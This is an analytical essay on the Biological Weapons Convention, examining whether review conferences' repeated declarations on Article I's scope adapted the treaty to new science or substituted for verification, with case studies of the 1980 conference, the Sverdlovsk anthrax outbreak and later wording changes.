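# The flexible scope of the Biological Weapons Convention: adaptation to new science or a substitute for action?

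## The ban, its review conferences and the two views of their record

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans biological weapons, meaning disease-causing organisms and toxins (poisons made by living things) held for hostile use. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), counted 189 member states.

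Governments settled the Convention's text in 1971, before anyone had spliced genes from one organism into another, and they have never amended it. Instead they meet about every five years at review conferences, where they have repeatedly declared that the ban covers new developments in biology. On the adaptation view, these declarations kept the Convention adequate as science changed. On the substitution view, they took the place of harder measures such as inspections, or concealed that governments had agreed on none. Guthrie (2026), in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, reports that the chair of the current talks on strengthening the treaty opened the August session with recent news of AI-designed viruses never seen in nature. The ban's wording covers such viruses, but the two views disagree about how much that coverage achieves.

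### What Article I bans

Article I contains the ban. Each member state undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the items defined in the article's two short paragraphs.

The first paragraph bans "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production" in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventive, as a vaccine is). Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. An outright ban on the agents would close hospital laboratories. The treaty contains no list of forbidden germs, and whether a state may hold an agent depends on its purpose.

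Article I permits a public health institute to keep a few vials of the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine. But if the institute grew the same strain by the hundred kilograms, dried it and milled it into a powder fine enough to inhale, with no vaccine programme that could use such an amount, the state that runs it would be in breach, even though the bacterium's genes had not changed. Quantity is only a clue to purpose. A vaccine factory can lawfully run large fermenters, and a single vial breaks the ban if a government keeps it as seed stock for a weapons plant.

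The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile ends. It bans them in any quantity, so even one bomb built to scatter the anthrax powder would violate the treaty. An ordinary crop sprayer could also scatter the powder, but the treaty doesn't ban it unless someone adapts it for that purpose.

The words about origin and method of production matter most for new science. Ricin from castor beans and ricin from an engineered microbe have the same legal status. In the treaty, the phrase follows "toxins" and might apply only to them, so later conferences applied it to microbes as well. However, Nicholas Sims, a leading scholar of the treaty's development, points out in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) that the list of forbidden activities omits the word "research".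 Laboratory work that might one day help a weapons maker is therefore outside the explicit ban until somebody begins to develop or produce something.

Banning weapons by purpose predates the BWC and was a deliberate response to scientific change. *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (Zanders, 2025) traces the approach to the committees that prepared the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934. They had to separate poisons meant for war from chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. They rejected a list because nobody could keep it up to date. They also rejected definitions by toxicity, lethality or chemical structure, largely because chemists would probably soon discover new compounds. A corrected British draft of April 1933 contained the first version of the general purpose criterion, as this approach is now known.

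Defining the ban by purpose makes compliance harder to check. A customs officer can compare a shipment with a list, but judging its purpose means finding out what the owner intends, which is easy to hide because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, a reference profile of the hazard, accepts that assessing compliance depends partly on how people understand and apply the criterion, and that grey areas exist. A ban of this kind hardly needs new wording when science advances, but it does need some way of finding out what states are doing, and the rest of the treaty provides very little help with that.

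### The other articles and the review conference

Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons or help anyone else acquire them. Article IV obliges each state to enforce the ban at home, through whatever national measures are needed. Under Article V, members consult one another if a problem arises. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, though any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Under Article X, members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, cares about this article more than any other.

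Article XII required only one review conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was operating and to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to it. Members held that conference in 1980 and chose to hold more in 1986, 1991, 1996, 2001–2002, 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2022. The next is due by 2027.

Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) describe how review conferences run in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Delegates meet in Geneva, usually for three weeks. Governments make opening statements in a general debate, and a committee of all members discusses proposals. A drafting committee works on the text while the harder bargaining happens in informal consultations. A successful conference ends with a Final Declaration, which goes through the treaty article by article. Since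 2002, conferences have also adopted decisions and recommendations that set the work for the following years.

The Final Declaration contains what diplomats call additional understandings. Revill and colleagues give the official definition, which says that an understanding "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision, or guides states in carrying it out. Some understandings reaffirm the Convention's scope, while others have more substance. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, but the 1996 conference reaffirmed that use would violate the Convention, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. Article III prohibits transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", and Sims credits Finland with proposing in 1986 that members spell out that this includes recipients below the level of the state, a category that covers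 terrorist groups.

### Consensus and a staff of four

Every such statement needs consensus, which in practice means that no delegation objects strongly enough to block it. The rules of procedure allow a vote, but members have never held one. Rule 28 requires that "all efforts to achieve consensus have been exhausted", and the president must first defer the vote for 48 hours and keep trying for agreement. Revill and colleagues doubt that the rule is usable, since a president can hardly claim to have exhausted every effort before the final day.

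Guthrie, who has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006, takes the more favorable view of consensus, writing that delegations rarely get everything they want but can agree as long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses. The consensus rule also lets a very small minority block everyone else. According to CBW Events (2025), which publishes Guthrie's reports, annual meetings since the 2022 conference have been minimal because Russia objects to the terms on which observers take part and so prevents members from adopting rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke at the December 2025 meeting, which stayed procedural even though CBW Events found that none of them explicitly supported the Russian position.

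Consensus affects which kinds of text survive. Sims describes negotiators in 2006 reaching "consensus-by-deletion", striking out whatever anybody opposed. An inspectorate would cost governments money, open their laboratories to foreigners and bind them to new obligations, while a sentence restating the scope of Article I does none of these things. One would therefore expect declarations to pass and proposals for inspections to fail, even if the declarations had no influence on whether inspections were agreed.

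The resulting institution is tiny. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory guide with figures as of September 2024, puts the BWC's annual budget at just over $2.1 million. That is roughly a fortieth of the €87.6 million regular budget proposed in the draft 2025 programme of the chemical weapons treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2024), which counts industry inspections among its core activities. The BWC has no inspectorate. The 2006 conference created an Implementation Support Unit with three staff, and the 2022 conference added a fourth. The unit, part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva, services meetings, encourages more states to join, runs a database of assistance requests and offers, and handles the confidence-building measures, the yearly information returns that members have agreed to submit.

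The unit's mandate also runs only from one review conference to the next, so it would close if a conference failed to agree on renewal. Members have been wary of letting it do much. According to Sims, the 2006 conference would not even let it remind governments that their returns were overdue. It could only write to them three months before the deadline. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had sent in that year's return, and nobody checks the contents.

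### The adaptation view

Sims has made the fullest case that the declarations strengthened the Convention, which Sims describes as growing "endogenously", from within. The 1980 conference began to spell out what each article implied and record the results in a Final Declaration. Later conferences reaffirmed those statements, which Sims calls extended understandings, and added new ones. *A simple treaty, a complex fulfillment* (Sims, 2011) presents this body of understandings, definitions and procedures as an effort to make a sparse treaty more robust. The understandings bind members politically but create no new legal obligation.

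The best reason to restate a ban that already covers everything is that a treaty's effect depends on what its members agree it means. If biologists build something that the negotiators of 1971 never imagined, a government could argue that the treaty's wording does not cover it. A recorded agreement among all members makes that argument much harder to sustain. In the speech *What future for biological disarmament?*, given to a fortieth-anniversary meeting in 2015, Sims said that some people had feared in 1986 that new micro-organisms, toxins or bioregulators (substances that control processes in the body) might escape the ban. The fear was misplaced in Sims's view, and it faded once members had reasserted the scope.

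A formal amendment would have been more cumbersome. As NTI explains, an amendment takes effect only for the states that accept it, and only after a majority has done so. Members could have ended up under two versions of the same ban. An additional understanding applies to all of them at once and needs no parliament to ratify it. Raxter (2021) makes a bolder legal argument, that the meaning of Article I has changed through an evolutive approach to interpretation, which allows the meaning of treaty terms to develop over time. If that is right, the treaty has adapted to new science without a change to its text.

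Governments also treat the Final Declarations as having some force. In 2006 the conference president proposed a line recognising "the enduring value of previous Final Declarations", and the United States had it removed. Sims traces the objection to language from the 1990s in which members had praised verification, meaning agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for judging whether states comply. A delegation would be unlikely to object to the line if it thought such statements had no force.

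Other writers support the view by pointing to the treaty's results. Zanders infers that the norm is strong from the fact that no state, inside or outside the Convention, will admit to an offensive biological weapons programme. Guthrie observes that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. These are fair points about the treaty as a whole, but they are weak evidence for the effect of the declarations in particular. Biological weapons might have stayed rare because armies found them hard to use. Governments might deny having them because the original ban was clear enough in 1972, and some of those denials could be false.

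Sims (2001) criticized the treaty's condition in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*. Sims (2006) wrote that the Convention "suffers from an institutional deficit" compared with most other arms control treaties, especially the chemical weapons treaty. The remedies proposed in 2006 were modest: an annual meeting with a broad agenda or a standing oversight committee, backed by scientific and legal advisory panels and a permanent secretariat. The whole arrangement could have lapsed at the next review conference unless members renewed it. Members created only the three-person unit, and Sims thought that relying on it alone was "asking too much of it".

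Sims, the main theorist of adaptation, therefore believes both that the declarations succeeded and that members failed to build the institution around them. These beliefs are consistent because the declarations had the specific purpose of keeping the ban's coverage beyond dispute. By 2015 Sims thought the main weakness was a lack of reassurance, since members had never worked out how to show one another that they were keeping their promise. He no longer ranked the institutional deficit first because members were reducing it, though very slowly.

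Sims argued in 2007 that the internal process would make amendments and new legal obligations unnecessary as long as it generated confidence and made the Convention more credible. On that account, the declarations are meant to stand in for binding measures, provided that confidence grows. In 2015, however, Sims judged that doubts persist and erode the Convention's credibility. If so, the condition has not been met, and a reader could reach the substitution view from Sims's own premises.

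### The substitution view

The substitution view has no single theorist of comparable standing. It draws on various people who list what the Convention lacks, several of whom also defend the treaty. VERTIC, a London centre that specialises in verification, calls the BWC "startlingly under-resourced for the scale of the task" in the issue of its bulletin that carries Zanders's article. Zanders notes that the Convention lacks verification machinery, a mechanism for assessing science between review conferences, and institutional permanence.

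The clearest example for this view is science review, the regular expert assessment of what new technology means for the treaty. Article XII expressly requires the conferences to take new science into account. Revill and colleagues conclude that the conferences have "never really undertaken a systematic in-depth review" of it, and cite a similar judgement by Sims from 2011. Yet the conferences declared that Article I applied to all new developments. A critic can fairly object that the members answered the legal question of whether the ban covers a new technique, which they could do without understanding it, but not the harder questions of what the technique makes possible and how anyone would notice its misuse.

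*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, argues that very broad coverage also creates problems. It accepts that the breadth of the general purpose criterion helped the treaty to endure scientific progress, but argues that the same breadth now "situates modern disputes as interpretive arguments". If everything is covered in principle, a dispute over a particular laboratory becomes a dispute about the purpose of its work, and the Convention has no body that could settle it.

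None of this yet shows that the declarations *caused* anything. The substitution view comes in two forms, and they need quite different evidence.

The strong form of this view is that reaffirmations of scope reduced the pressure for action. A government that opposed inspections could cite the declaration as evidence that the treaty was already adequate. Governments that wanted inspections could accept an agreed text and push less hard the next time. Or the drafting might use up the conference's three weeks. An expert whom Revill and colleagues interviewed raised a similar concern, that going straight into negotiations over additional understandings can lock delegations into wording and "reopen old arguments". This is one person's remark about the order of an agenda, but it shows how a declaration could crowd out other business.

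The weak form is the smaller claim that the declaration made the deadlock look like progress. The action failed for other reasons, such as rivalry between great powers or commercial secrecy, and would have failed without any declaration. Sims's account of 2006 gives this some support, perhaps unintentionally. It counts the recovery of a Final Declaration among the conference's five principal successes, but explains that success chiefly by the fact that "everyone set their sights low". Verification was off the agenda. But Sims, the treaty's best-known scholar, says all of this openly in the same article, so the deadlock was not very well hidden. The weak form matters only if somebody with influence, such as a minister or a legislature, took the declaration for more than it was.

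### What would count as evidence

Consensus makes it easier to adopt declarations that require little of states than measures that require a lot. When a declaration passes in the same month that a proposal fails, the timing is therefore almost no evidence that one caused the other. Who stopped the proposal, and the reasons they gave, are better evidence.

The strong form would gain support if a delegation had opposed a measure by arguing that Article I already covered the problem, or if a sponsor had dropped or weakened a proposal once the declaration was assured. It would lose support if the blocking government had objected for years on unrelated grounds, or if demands for action continued or grew after the declaration. The review conference of 2001–2002 offers a comparison because it ended without a Final Declaration. If declarations relieve pressure to act, their absence should have made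 action at least a little easier.

Evidence for the weak form would be a gap between what a conference achieved and what governments said it had achieved. Officials would have to present a reaffirmation of scope as an answer to the problem that the failed measure addressed. A conference that plainly recorded its disagreement would be evidence against the weak form.

The adaptation view holds only if some government or serious expert had a real doubt about what the ban covered and a declaration then settled it. The case is stronger if states later relied on the understanding, for example in national laws, or if no government afterwards argued that a new kind of agent fell outside the ban. If nobody had doubted the coverage, the declaration may have been harmless, but it adapted nothing. A state that accepted the full scope of Article I in public while building weapons in secret would show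 that agreement on scope does not ensure compliance.

Delegations' motives will often remain unknown. Delegations bargain in private and seldom say that they are content to let a proposal die, so the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that they lacked that motive. A single conference can also support more than one view, if its declaration cleared up a doubt about new organisms and a foreign ministry then cited it as proof that it had dealt with inspections.

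## The 1980 declaration that Article I was sufficient, and the Soviet programme

The First Review Conference met in Geneva from 3 to 21 March 1980, and 53 member states took part. On the last day they agreed by consensus that Article I "has proved sufficiently comprehensive to have covered recent scientific and technological developments". This was the first time members had reaffirmed the treaty's scope in the light of new science, and the finding was correct. But the Soviet Union, which joined the consensus, was running a secret biological weapons programme at the time. It was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the states that receive other countries' ratifications, along with the United States and the United Kingdom.

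### The science behind the finding

The worry in 1980 was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The committee that prepared the conference had asked the treaty's three depositary governments for a paper on new science. The University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a lecture on the history of the treaty (also abbreviated BTWC), reproduces the main passage. The three governments conceded that the technique could make it easier to modify microbes for warfare, but they thought the results were unlikely to improve on natural agents enough to create "compelling new motives" for illegal production in the foreseeable future. Sweden was more worried, because it thought that weapons makers could use the technique to alter known agents, and it would not rule out entirely new ones.

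Most delegations agreed with the depositaries. In its disarmament yearbook, the United Nations (1981) reports that the other participants accepted their conclusion that the new biology had not substantially changed anyone's ability or incentive to make biological weapons. According to the yearbook, the depositaries based this conclusion on their view that the Convention adequately covered the new developments. If that summary is accurate, the reasoning was poor, because a technique the Convention covers can still make weapons easier to produce or increase the incentive to make them.

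The Final Declaration included the legal finding but left out the forecast, which was fortunate because the forecast did not hold up well. In 1986 the United Kingdom told the next review conference that the technology had "greater potential than was perhaps evident at the time". The legal finding did not need correcting, but its wording covered only "recent" developments, not future ones, and later conferences broadened it. To monitor future science, members agreed only that the UN would circulate whatever information governments chose to send in.

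The declaration does not appear to have settled a real doubt. According to the United Nations, the discussion of Articles I to IV produced no controversy, and delegates generally felt that genetic engineering did not jeopardise the treaty's coverage. At most, the adaptation view can claim that members took a sensible precaution by putting an agreed reading on record before anyone had a motive to dispute it. Pearson (2001) makes much the same case for a later declaration in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*.

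### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Outsiders had little idea how many. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported in 1980 that the epidemic had apparently killed hundreds. Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy specimens* later put the number at nearly 70.

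American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military facility in the city. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) records their reasoning. An interagency committee argued that the number of victims pointed to more of the agent than anyone could reasonably need for "prophylactic, protection, or other peaceful purposes", a phrase very close to the wording of Article I. The committee considered and rejected other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme. It thought it highly probable that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part. It accepted that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks, but thought the evidence too weak to show that the facility was currently producing weapons.

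The United States put the question to Moscow on 17 March 1980, four days before the conference was due to end. Earle, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recorded how congressional leaders reacted when briefed in *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question* (1980). Representative Clement Zablocki asked whether the conference could stay in session until the Soviet government replied. Senator Frank Church asked what Washington would do if the answer was no.

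The Soviet foreign ministry replied on 20 March, in a statement translated in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). It confirmed an outbreak but called it an ordinary one among animals, and said that people had fallen ill after eating meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. The ministry denied that this had anything to do with the Convention and accused the Americans of using an invented pretext to "cast a shadow" on the treaty while members were reviewing it. The American diplomat who received the statement replied that the evidence was growing and the United States had to raise the matter before the conference closed.

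The next day the delegates adopted the Final Declaration, with the United States and the Soviet Union joining the consensus. The two countries argued in the conference hall only afterwards. The American delegation said that it was consulting the Soviet Union under Article V about whether a lethal agent had been present in quantities inconsistent with the treaty. The Soviet delegation repeated the explanation about meat and insisted that its government had always scrupulously observed the Convention. Both delegations then described the conference as a success.

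### How the facts came out

The dispute went on for more than a decade. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that by the end of March 1980 the Carter administration had decided to reject the Soviet account outright. Allies were more careful. In April the British minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament only that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" and that Britain supported the American request for clarification (Hansard, 1980). In May Soviet doctors published an article that traced the human cases to infected livestock but gave no number of victims and did not mention any deaths.

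According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the American accusation came soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when each government expected propaganda from the other. The Reagan administration later made Sverdlovsk a main part of its case that Moscow was violating the treaty. In 1989 the State Department was still asking the Soviet government for clarification about the facility.

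In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ended the main argument about the Sverdlovsk outbreak when he told an interviewer that the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time. He also acknowledged the wider programme. Pearson (1997), in *The Fourth BWC Review Conference*, writes that it continued through March 1992, seventeen years after the treaty entered into force and twelve years after the 1980 declaration. In 1996 the British government called it a "massive" programme that the Soviet Union had run illegally for years.

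Independent evidence on the outbreak came in 1994. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier leaned towards the Soviet explanation, went to the city with a team that interviewed victims' relatives and worked with local pathologists. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. They concluded that the anthrax pathogen had escaped into the air from the facility and caused the epidemic.

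Their map shows where the anthrax came from, but not why it was there. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who headed Russia's biological defence, said that work at the facility in 1979 had included developing an anthrax vaccine, and he continued to doubt that the facility was the source. Because vaccine work can be lawful, an airborne leak from a military laboratory is strong grounds for suspicion but does not prove a breach. Proving this one took an admission from Russia, which came after the Soviet Union had collapsed and was not the result of any procedure under the treaty.

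### Whether different wording would have helped

A ban on listed agents would have covered anthrax, since nobody doubted that it could be used as a weapon. The Soviet Union would have broken that ban too, and presumably denied it just as firmly.

More detail about genetic engineering would not have helped either, because the American accusation did not depend on any new technique. Fixed limits on quantity would have avoided the argument about how much anthrax a vaccine programme needs, but someone would still have had to enter the facilities and measure the stocks. The Soviet government had declared in June 1975 that it held none of the agents or weapons banned by Article I, so the dispute was about the facts rather than the meaning of the treaty.

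The part of the 1980 declaration most likely to have given false comfort is the paragraph on Article II, which obliges members to destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use. In that paragraph the conference welcomed statements by several members that they had no such weapons, and said it believed these voluntary declarations increased confidence. The Soviet Union had made such a declaration in 1975. According to the United Nations, a few delegations thought that certain governments had hedged their assurances, and others wanted some check on whether states had really destroyed their stocks. The conference did not create one.

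### Sweden's proposal and who stopped it

In 1980, members considered a Swedish plan to change how they handled suspected violations. Sweden wanted to amend the treaty and set up a permanent consultative committee of member states. At a member's request, the committee would arrange fact-finding, including site visits, and report to all members. A complaint would go to the Security Council only after these options had been exhausted. Sweden also wanted members to establish that bringing a complaint to the Council was a procedural matter, so that no permanent member could veto it. Many delegations, including Canada and Pakistan, supported at least part of the plan or thought it worth considering further.

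The Soviet Union and most of its East European allies opposed it. Soviet delegates said that the treaty was operating admirably and that there was no need to worry about non-existent problems. The opponents stated their "firm resolve to object" to any amendment, arguing that it would weaken the Convention. The Soviet Union was probably protecting its secret biological weapons programme, though its diplomats in Geneva may not have known about it.

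Britain also opposed amending the treaty. It argued that nobody could say the complaints procedure had failed, because nobody had used it, and that an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States saw no need for an amendment either, which was odd for a government about to accuse another member of a breach. The review committee submitted its report on 18 March, one day after the Americans had put their question to Moscow, so nearly all of this debate took place before the suspicion became official.

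The reaffirmation of Article I's scope did not displace Sweden's proposal for a committee in 1980. In the objections recorded by the United Nations, governments said that the complaints procedure was good enough or that amendments were dangerous. None is reported as arguing that the committee was unnecessary because the ban already covered new science. The idea behind the proposal was also older than the declaration. In the history published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Sims describes how neutral and non-aligned states led by Alva Myrdal of Sweden sought a veto-free first stage for complaints while the treaty was being negotiated. They failed in 1971, before there was any declaration on scope.

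A different part of the Final Declaration did take the amendment's place. The American delegation suggested using the declaration to address members' concerns. Britain offered to clarify the wording of Article V, perhaps so that a complaint would automatically create a committee of experts. The final text was weaker. It recognised any member's right to request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all members, but provided for no standing committee or site visits. Members later added deadlines, including a requirement that the formal meeting take place within 60 days of a request (CBRNe World, *Treaties are like roses*, 2022).

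Governments that opposed a binding measure did offer an agreed statement as a substitute in this case. But the statement concerned Article V, and without it Sweden would probably have got nothing, since all three depositaries opposed amending the treaty. Sweden called the statement a step in the right direction but kept pressing the issue, telling the UN General Assembly that autumn that the matter was of great urgency. The declaration itself records "differing views" on whether Article V was adequate and postpones the question to "an appropriate time", which makes clear that the question was unresolved.

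The conference president and Norway both presented the finding on science as an achievement. In closing the conference, the president called it especially significant, because scientific progress in other fields had led to newer and more dangerous weapons. Norway repeated the finding at the General Assembly, which welcomed the declaration in December without a vote. This gives the weak form of the substitution view a little support. But neither offered the finding as an answer to Sweden, and Cyprus said at the conference that fears about the lack of effective verification machinery were justified.

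Sweden's amendment also probably would not have exposed the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union could have declined to accept it and would then have had no obligations to the new committee. Other members might have learned something from that refusal, but not what was inside the facility at Sverdlovsk.

### Coverage and compliance

A defender of the adaptation view can reply that the declaration dealt with coverage (whether the ban applies to a given agent or activity), not compliance (whether a state obeys the ban). On this view, it makes no sense to blame the declaration for Soviet cheating.

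That reply is largely right. Agreement on what the Convention covered was even useful in the Sverdlovsk affair. The American committee could test its evidence against a standard that the Soviet Union had accepted, and Moscow had to deny having weapons because it could not plausibly claim that they were legal. When Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, everyone could recognise it as a violation.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the Convention as a whole. "Adequate" can mean that the ban covers every new weapon, or that the treaty gives its members reasonable protection against such weapons. The 1980 finding supports only the first meaning. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositaries, broke the ban throughout its first seventeen years, which suggests that the treaty did not provide that protection.

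The two problems partly overlap because the ban is based on purpose. The Soviet Union could claim that its military anthrax laboratory at Sverdlovsk was part of a vaccine programme, and in 1980 the Convention's members gave nobody the job of judging such a claim.

Even after Russia's admission, members found it hard to discuss compliance in an agreed text. At the 1996 review conference, Pearson reports, the United States proposed a mild sentence noting Yeltsin's April 1992 decree, which promised that Russia would meet its obligations, and expressing hope that it would be fulfilled quickly. The United States still had concerns about whether the programme had ended. Neither Russia nor Iraq, which had also admitted to a weapons programme, wanted a specific mention, and the final text named neither country. The conference did agree on broader wording for Article I.

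## How one sentence came to cover all future science, 1986 to 2016

The 1980 finding covered only "recent" science, so on the narrowest reading it left open whether the Convention covered anything invented later. Between 1986 and 2006 members revised the statement several times, until it contained no date or list of sciences. These revisions are the best evidence for the adaptation view, because members changed the wording to address specific concerns experts had about it.

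### Naming the sciences

At the Second Review Conference, in September 1986, members declared that they were "conscious of apprehensions" about new science that could be used for hostile purposes. Pearson, who compared the successive texts in a 2001 paper, shows that they named microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology. They agreed that Article I applied to "all such developments". In a separate paragraph, they affirmed that the ban covered natural and artificially created agents, all toxins, whether or not they were proteins, and "synthetically produced analogues", which are close copies of natural toxins made by chemists.

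The point about proteins had some bearing on a dispute at the same conference. Revill and colleagues recount that the United States accused the Soviet Union of producing and using trichothecene mycotoxins, known as "Yellow Rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Soviet delegates denied it, and many scientists later doubted the charge. Trichothecenes are fungal poisons but not proteins, and after 1986 nobody could argue that this put them outside the ban. However, the wording could not settle the dispute, which was about whether anyone had used them.

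The 1986 text resolved most of the fears that Sims recalled about new organisms, toxins and bioregulators. The adaptation view depends on doubts of this kind. The 1991 conference kept the three fields and added the word "altered", so that a modified natural germ was treated the same way as one made from scratch.

In the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), members added molecular biology and "any applications resulting from genome studies" to the list, at a time when laboratories were starting to read the complete DNA of microbes. They also stated that the ban covered agents and toxins "as well as their components".

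Pearson thought the word "components" mattered. He describes a spectrum with poisons such as mustard gas at one end, infectious microbes at the other, and bioregulators and toxins in between. The chemical weapons treaty covers the poisons, the BWC covers the microbes, and both cover toxins. Pearson argued that once members had added "components", the overlap extended at least to bioregulators and peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), which can harm people without infecting them.

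Delegates to the 1996 conference added "genome studies" to the text, although they had little scientific analysis to work from. Only seven governments had sent background papers on new science. Britain's ran to eleven pages, the American one to eight and Germany's to one, while Finland sent a single line stating that it had made no relevant developments.

### Why members dropped the list

Most people who followed the treaty expected the list to keep growing. In mid-2001 Pearson co-directed a NATO workshop in Prague, attended by 49 people from 19 countries, more than half of them from or close to the governments that would negotiate at the next review conference. The organisers asked each main speaker whether the 1996 wording still covered developments in the speaker's field and, if not, which words to add. Pearson worried that a state might exploit a science missing from the list, but also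 thought the list was safer than it looked, because its terms were deliberately broad and the phrase "inter alia" (among other things) marked it as incomplete.

The conference of 2001–2002 ended without a Final Declaration, so members did not revise the list until 2006. By then there were many candidates to add, and Sims mentions proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins), bioinformatics, systems biology and synthetic biology in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Netherlands argued that nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) now needed a special mention.

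Members added none of them. Sims explains that the danger was people reading the list as exhaustive, however often the drafters wrote "for example". A longer list could make this worse. Readers can easily see three broad fields as illustrations, but if the text names a dozen, including several narrow specialities, a government accused of misusing a thirteenth has a better argument that members considered that field and left it out.

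The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) replaced the earlier list of fields with a single sentence. Members reaffirmed that the ban extends to "all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences" and to developments in any other science that bears on the treaty. This covered nanotechnology without naming it, along with anything that chemists, engineers or computer scientists might contribute. It also avoided suggesting that some fields were more dangerous than others.

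Sims notes that singling out nanotechnology might also have provoked disagreement. A conference that works by consensus tends to prefer vaguer text, which usually weakens the substance, but here the text that was easiest to agree on was also the better legal text.

But the 2006 sentence lost the "apprehensions" about misuse that members had recorded from 1986 to 1996 in the passage on new science.

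Taken literally, the sentence is also a little odd, because Article I bans agents, toxins and weapons that people hold for hostile purposes, not developments in science. Gene-editing techniques are lawful, and so is nearly everything laboratories do with them. The sensible reading is that no technique, however new, takes a weapon outside the ban.

### The order of the words

The 2006 conference made a smaller correction to the paragraph on agents. In 1996 members had written that the ban covered "all microbial or other biological agents or toxins, naturally or artificially created or altered". Because the phrase about artificial creation comes after "toxins", a reader could insist that it applies only to toxins, and that the sentence therefore does not mention artificial microbes.

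Sims traces the problem to an accidental reordering of clauses in 1991, which members repeated in 1996. The phrase had come first in 1986, and members moved it back there in 2006, so the text now covers "all naturally or artificially created or altered microbial and other biological agents and toxins". The adjectives now come directly before "microbial". Even if someone argued that they did not apply to toxins, it would not matter, because Article I itself covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

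This was worth doing by 2006, because four years earlier American researchers had built an infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, with no natural virus as a starting point. Even so, the doubt was slight. Sims says only that it "might have crept in" and names no government that raised it. The treaty's text sets no condition on where microbial agents come from, and in 1996 members had already applied Article I to all of genetic engineering. Supporters of the adaptation view can fairly cite this as an easy repair, made before anyone had a reason to exploit the gap.

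### What changed in 2011 and 2016

In 2011 India tried to expand the sentence to emphasize "regular and systematic review" of developments that bear directly on Article I. Its draft, in the BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), kept the 2006 wording and also recognized that someone might use new science for purposes contrary to the treaty, much as the old apprehensions clause had.

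The conference took up part of the idea. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) repeats the 2006 sentence unchanged, then notes that members had decided to make science a standing agenda item at their meetings from 2012 to 2015. India had proposed a statement, with no end date, that review was important. The decision covered only four years, but it was at least concrete, and it shows that reaffirming the convention's scope can help draw attention to a practical measure instead of pushing it aside.

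Members reaffirmed the scope again in 2016. In a written statement to Parliament on the result, the British minister Alan Duncan described Article I as applying to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields "that have no peaceful purpose" (Duncan, 2017). The qualification makes clear that the ban does not cover peaceful science, but it does not narrow the ban, because purpose has been the test since 1972.

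Duncan's statement is also evidence on whether governments used such declarations to cover up a lack of action. After listing what members had agreed, Duncan told Parliament that a more ambitious work plan had "proved impossible to secure", although an overwhelming majority of members supported it. A minister who wanted the scope statement to make up for the lack of action would have left that out.

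### How much legal weight the statements have

The additional understandings bind members only politically, and Pearson insists that review conferences do not change the treaty's prohibitions. The understandings still have some legal effect, because they can influence how lawyers read the treaty's binding text.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3)(a), the interpreter must also take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". The question is whether a paragraph in a Final Declaration counts as such an agreement.

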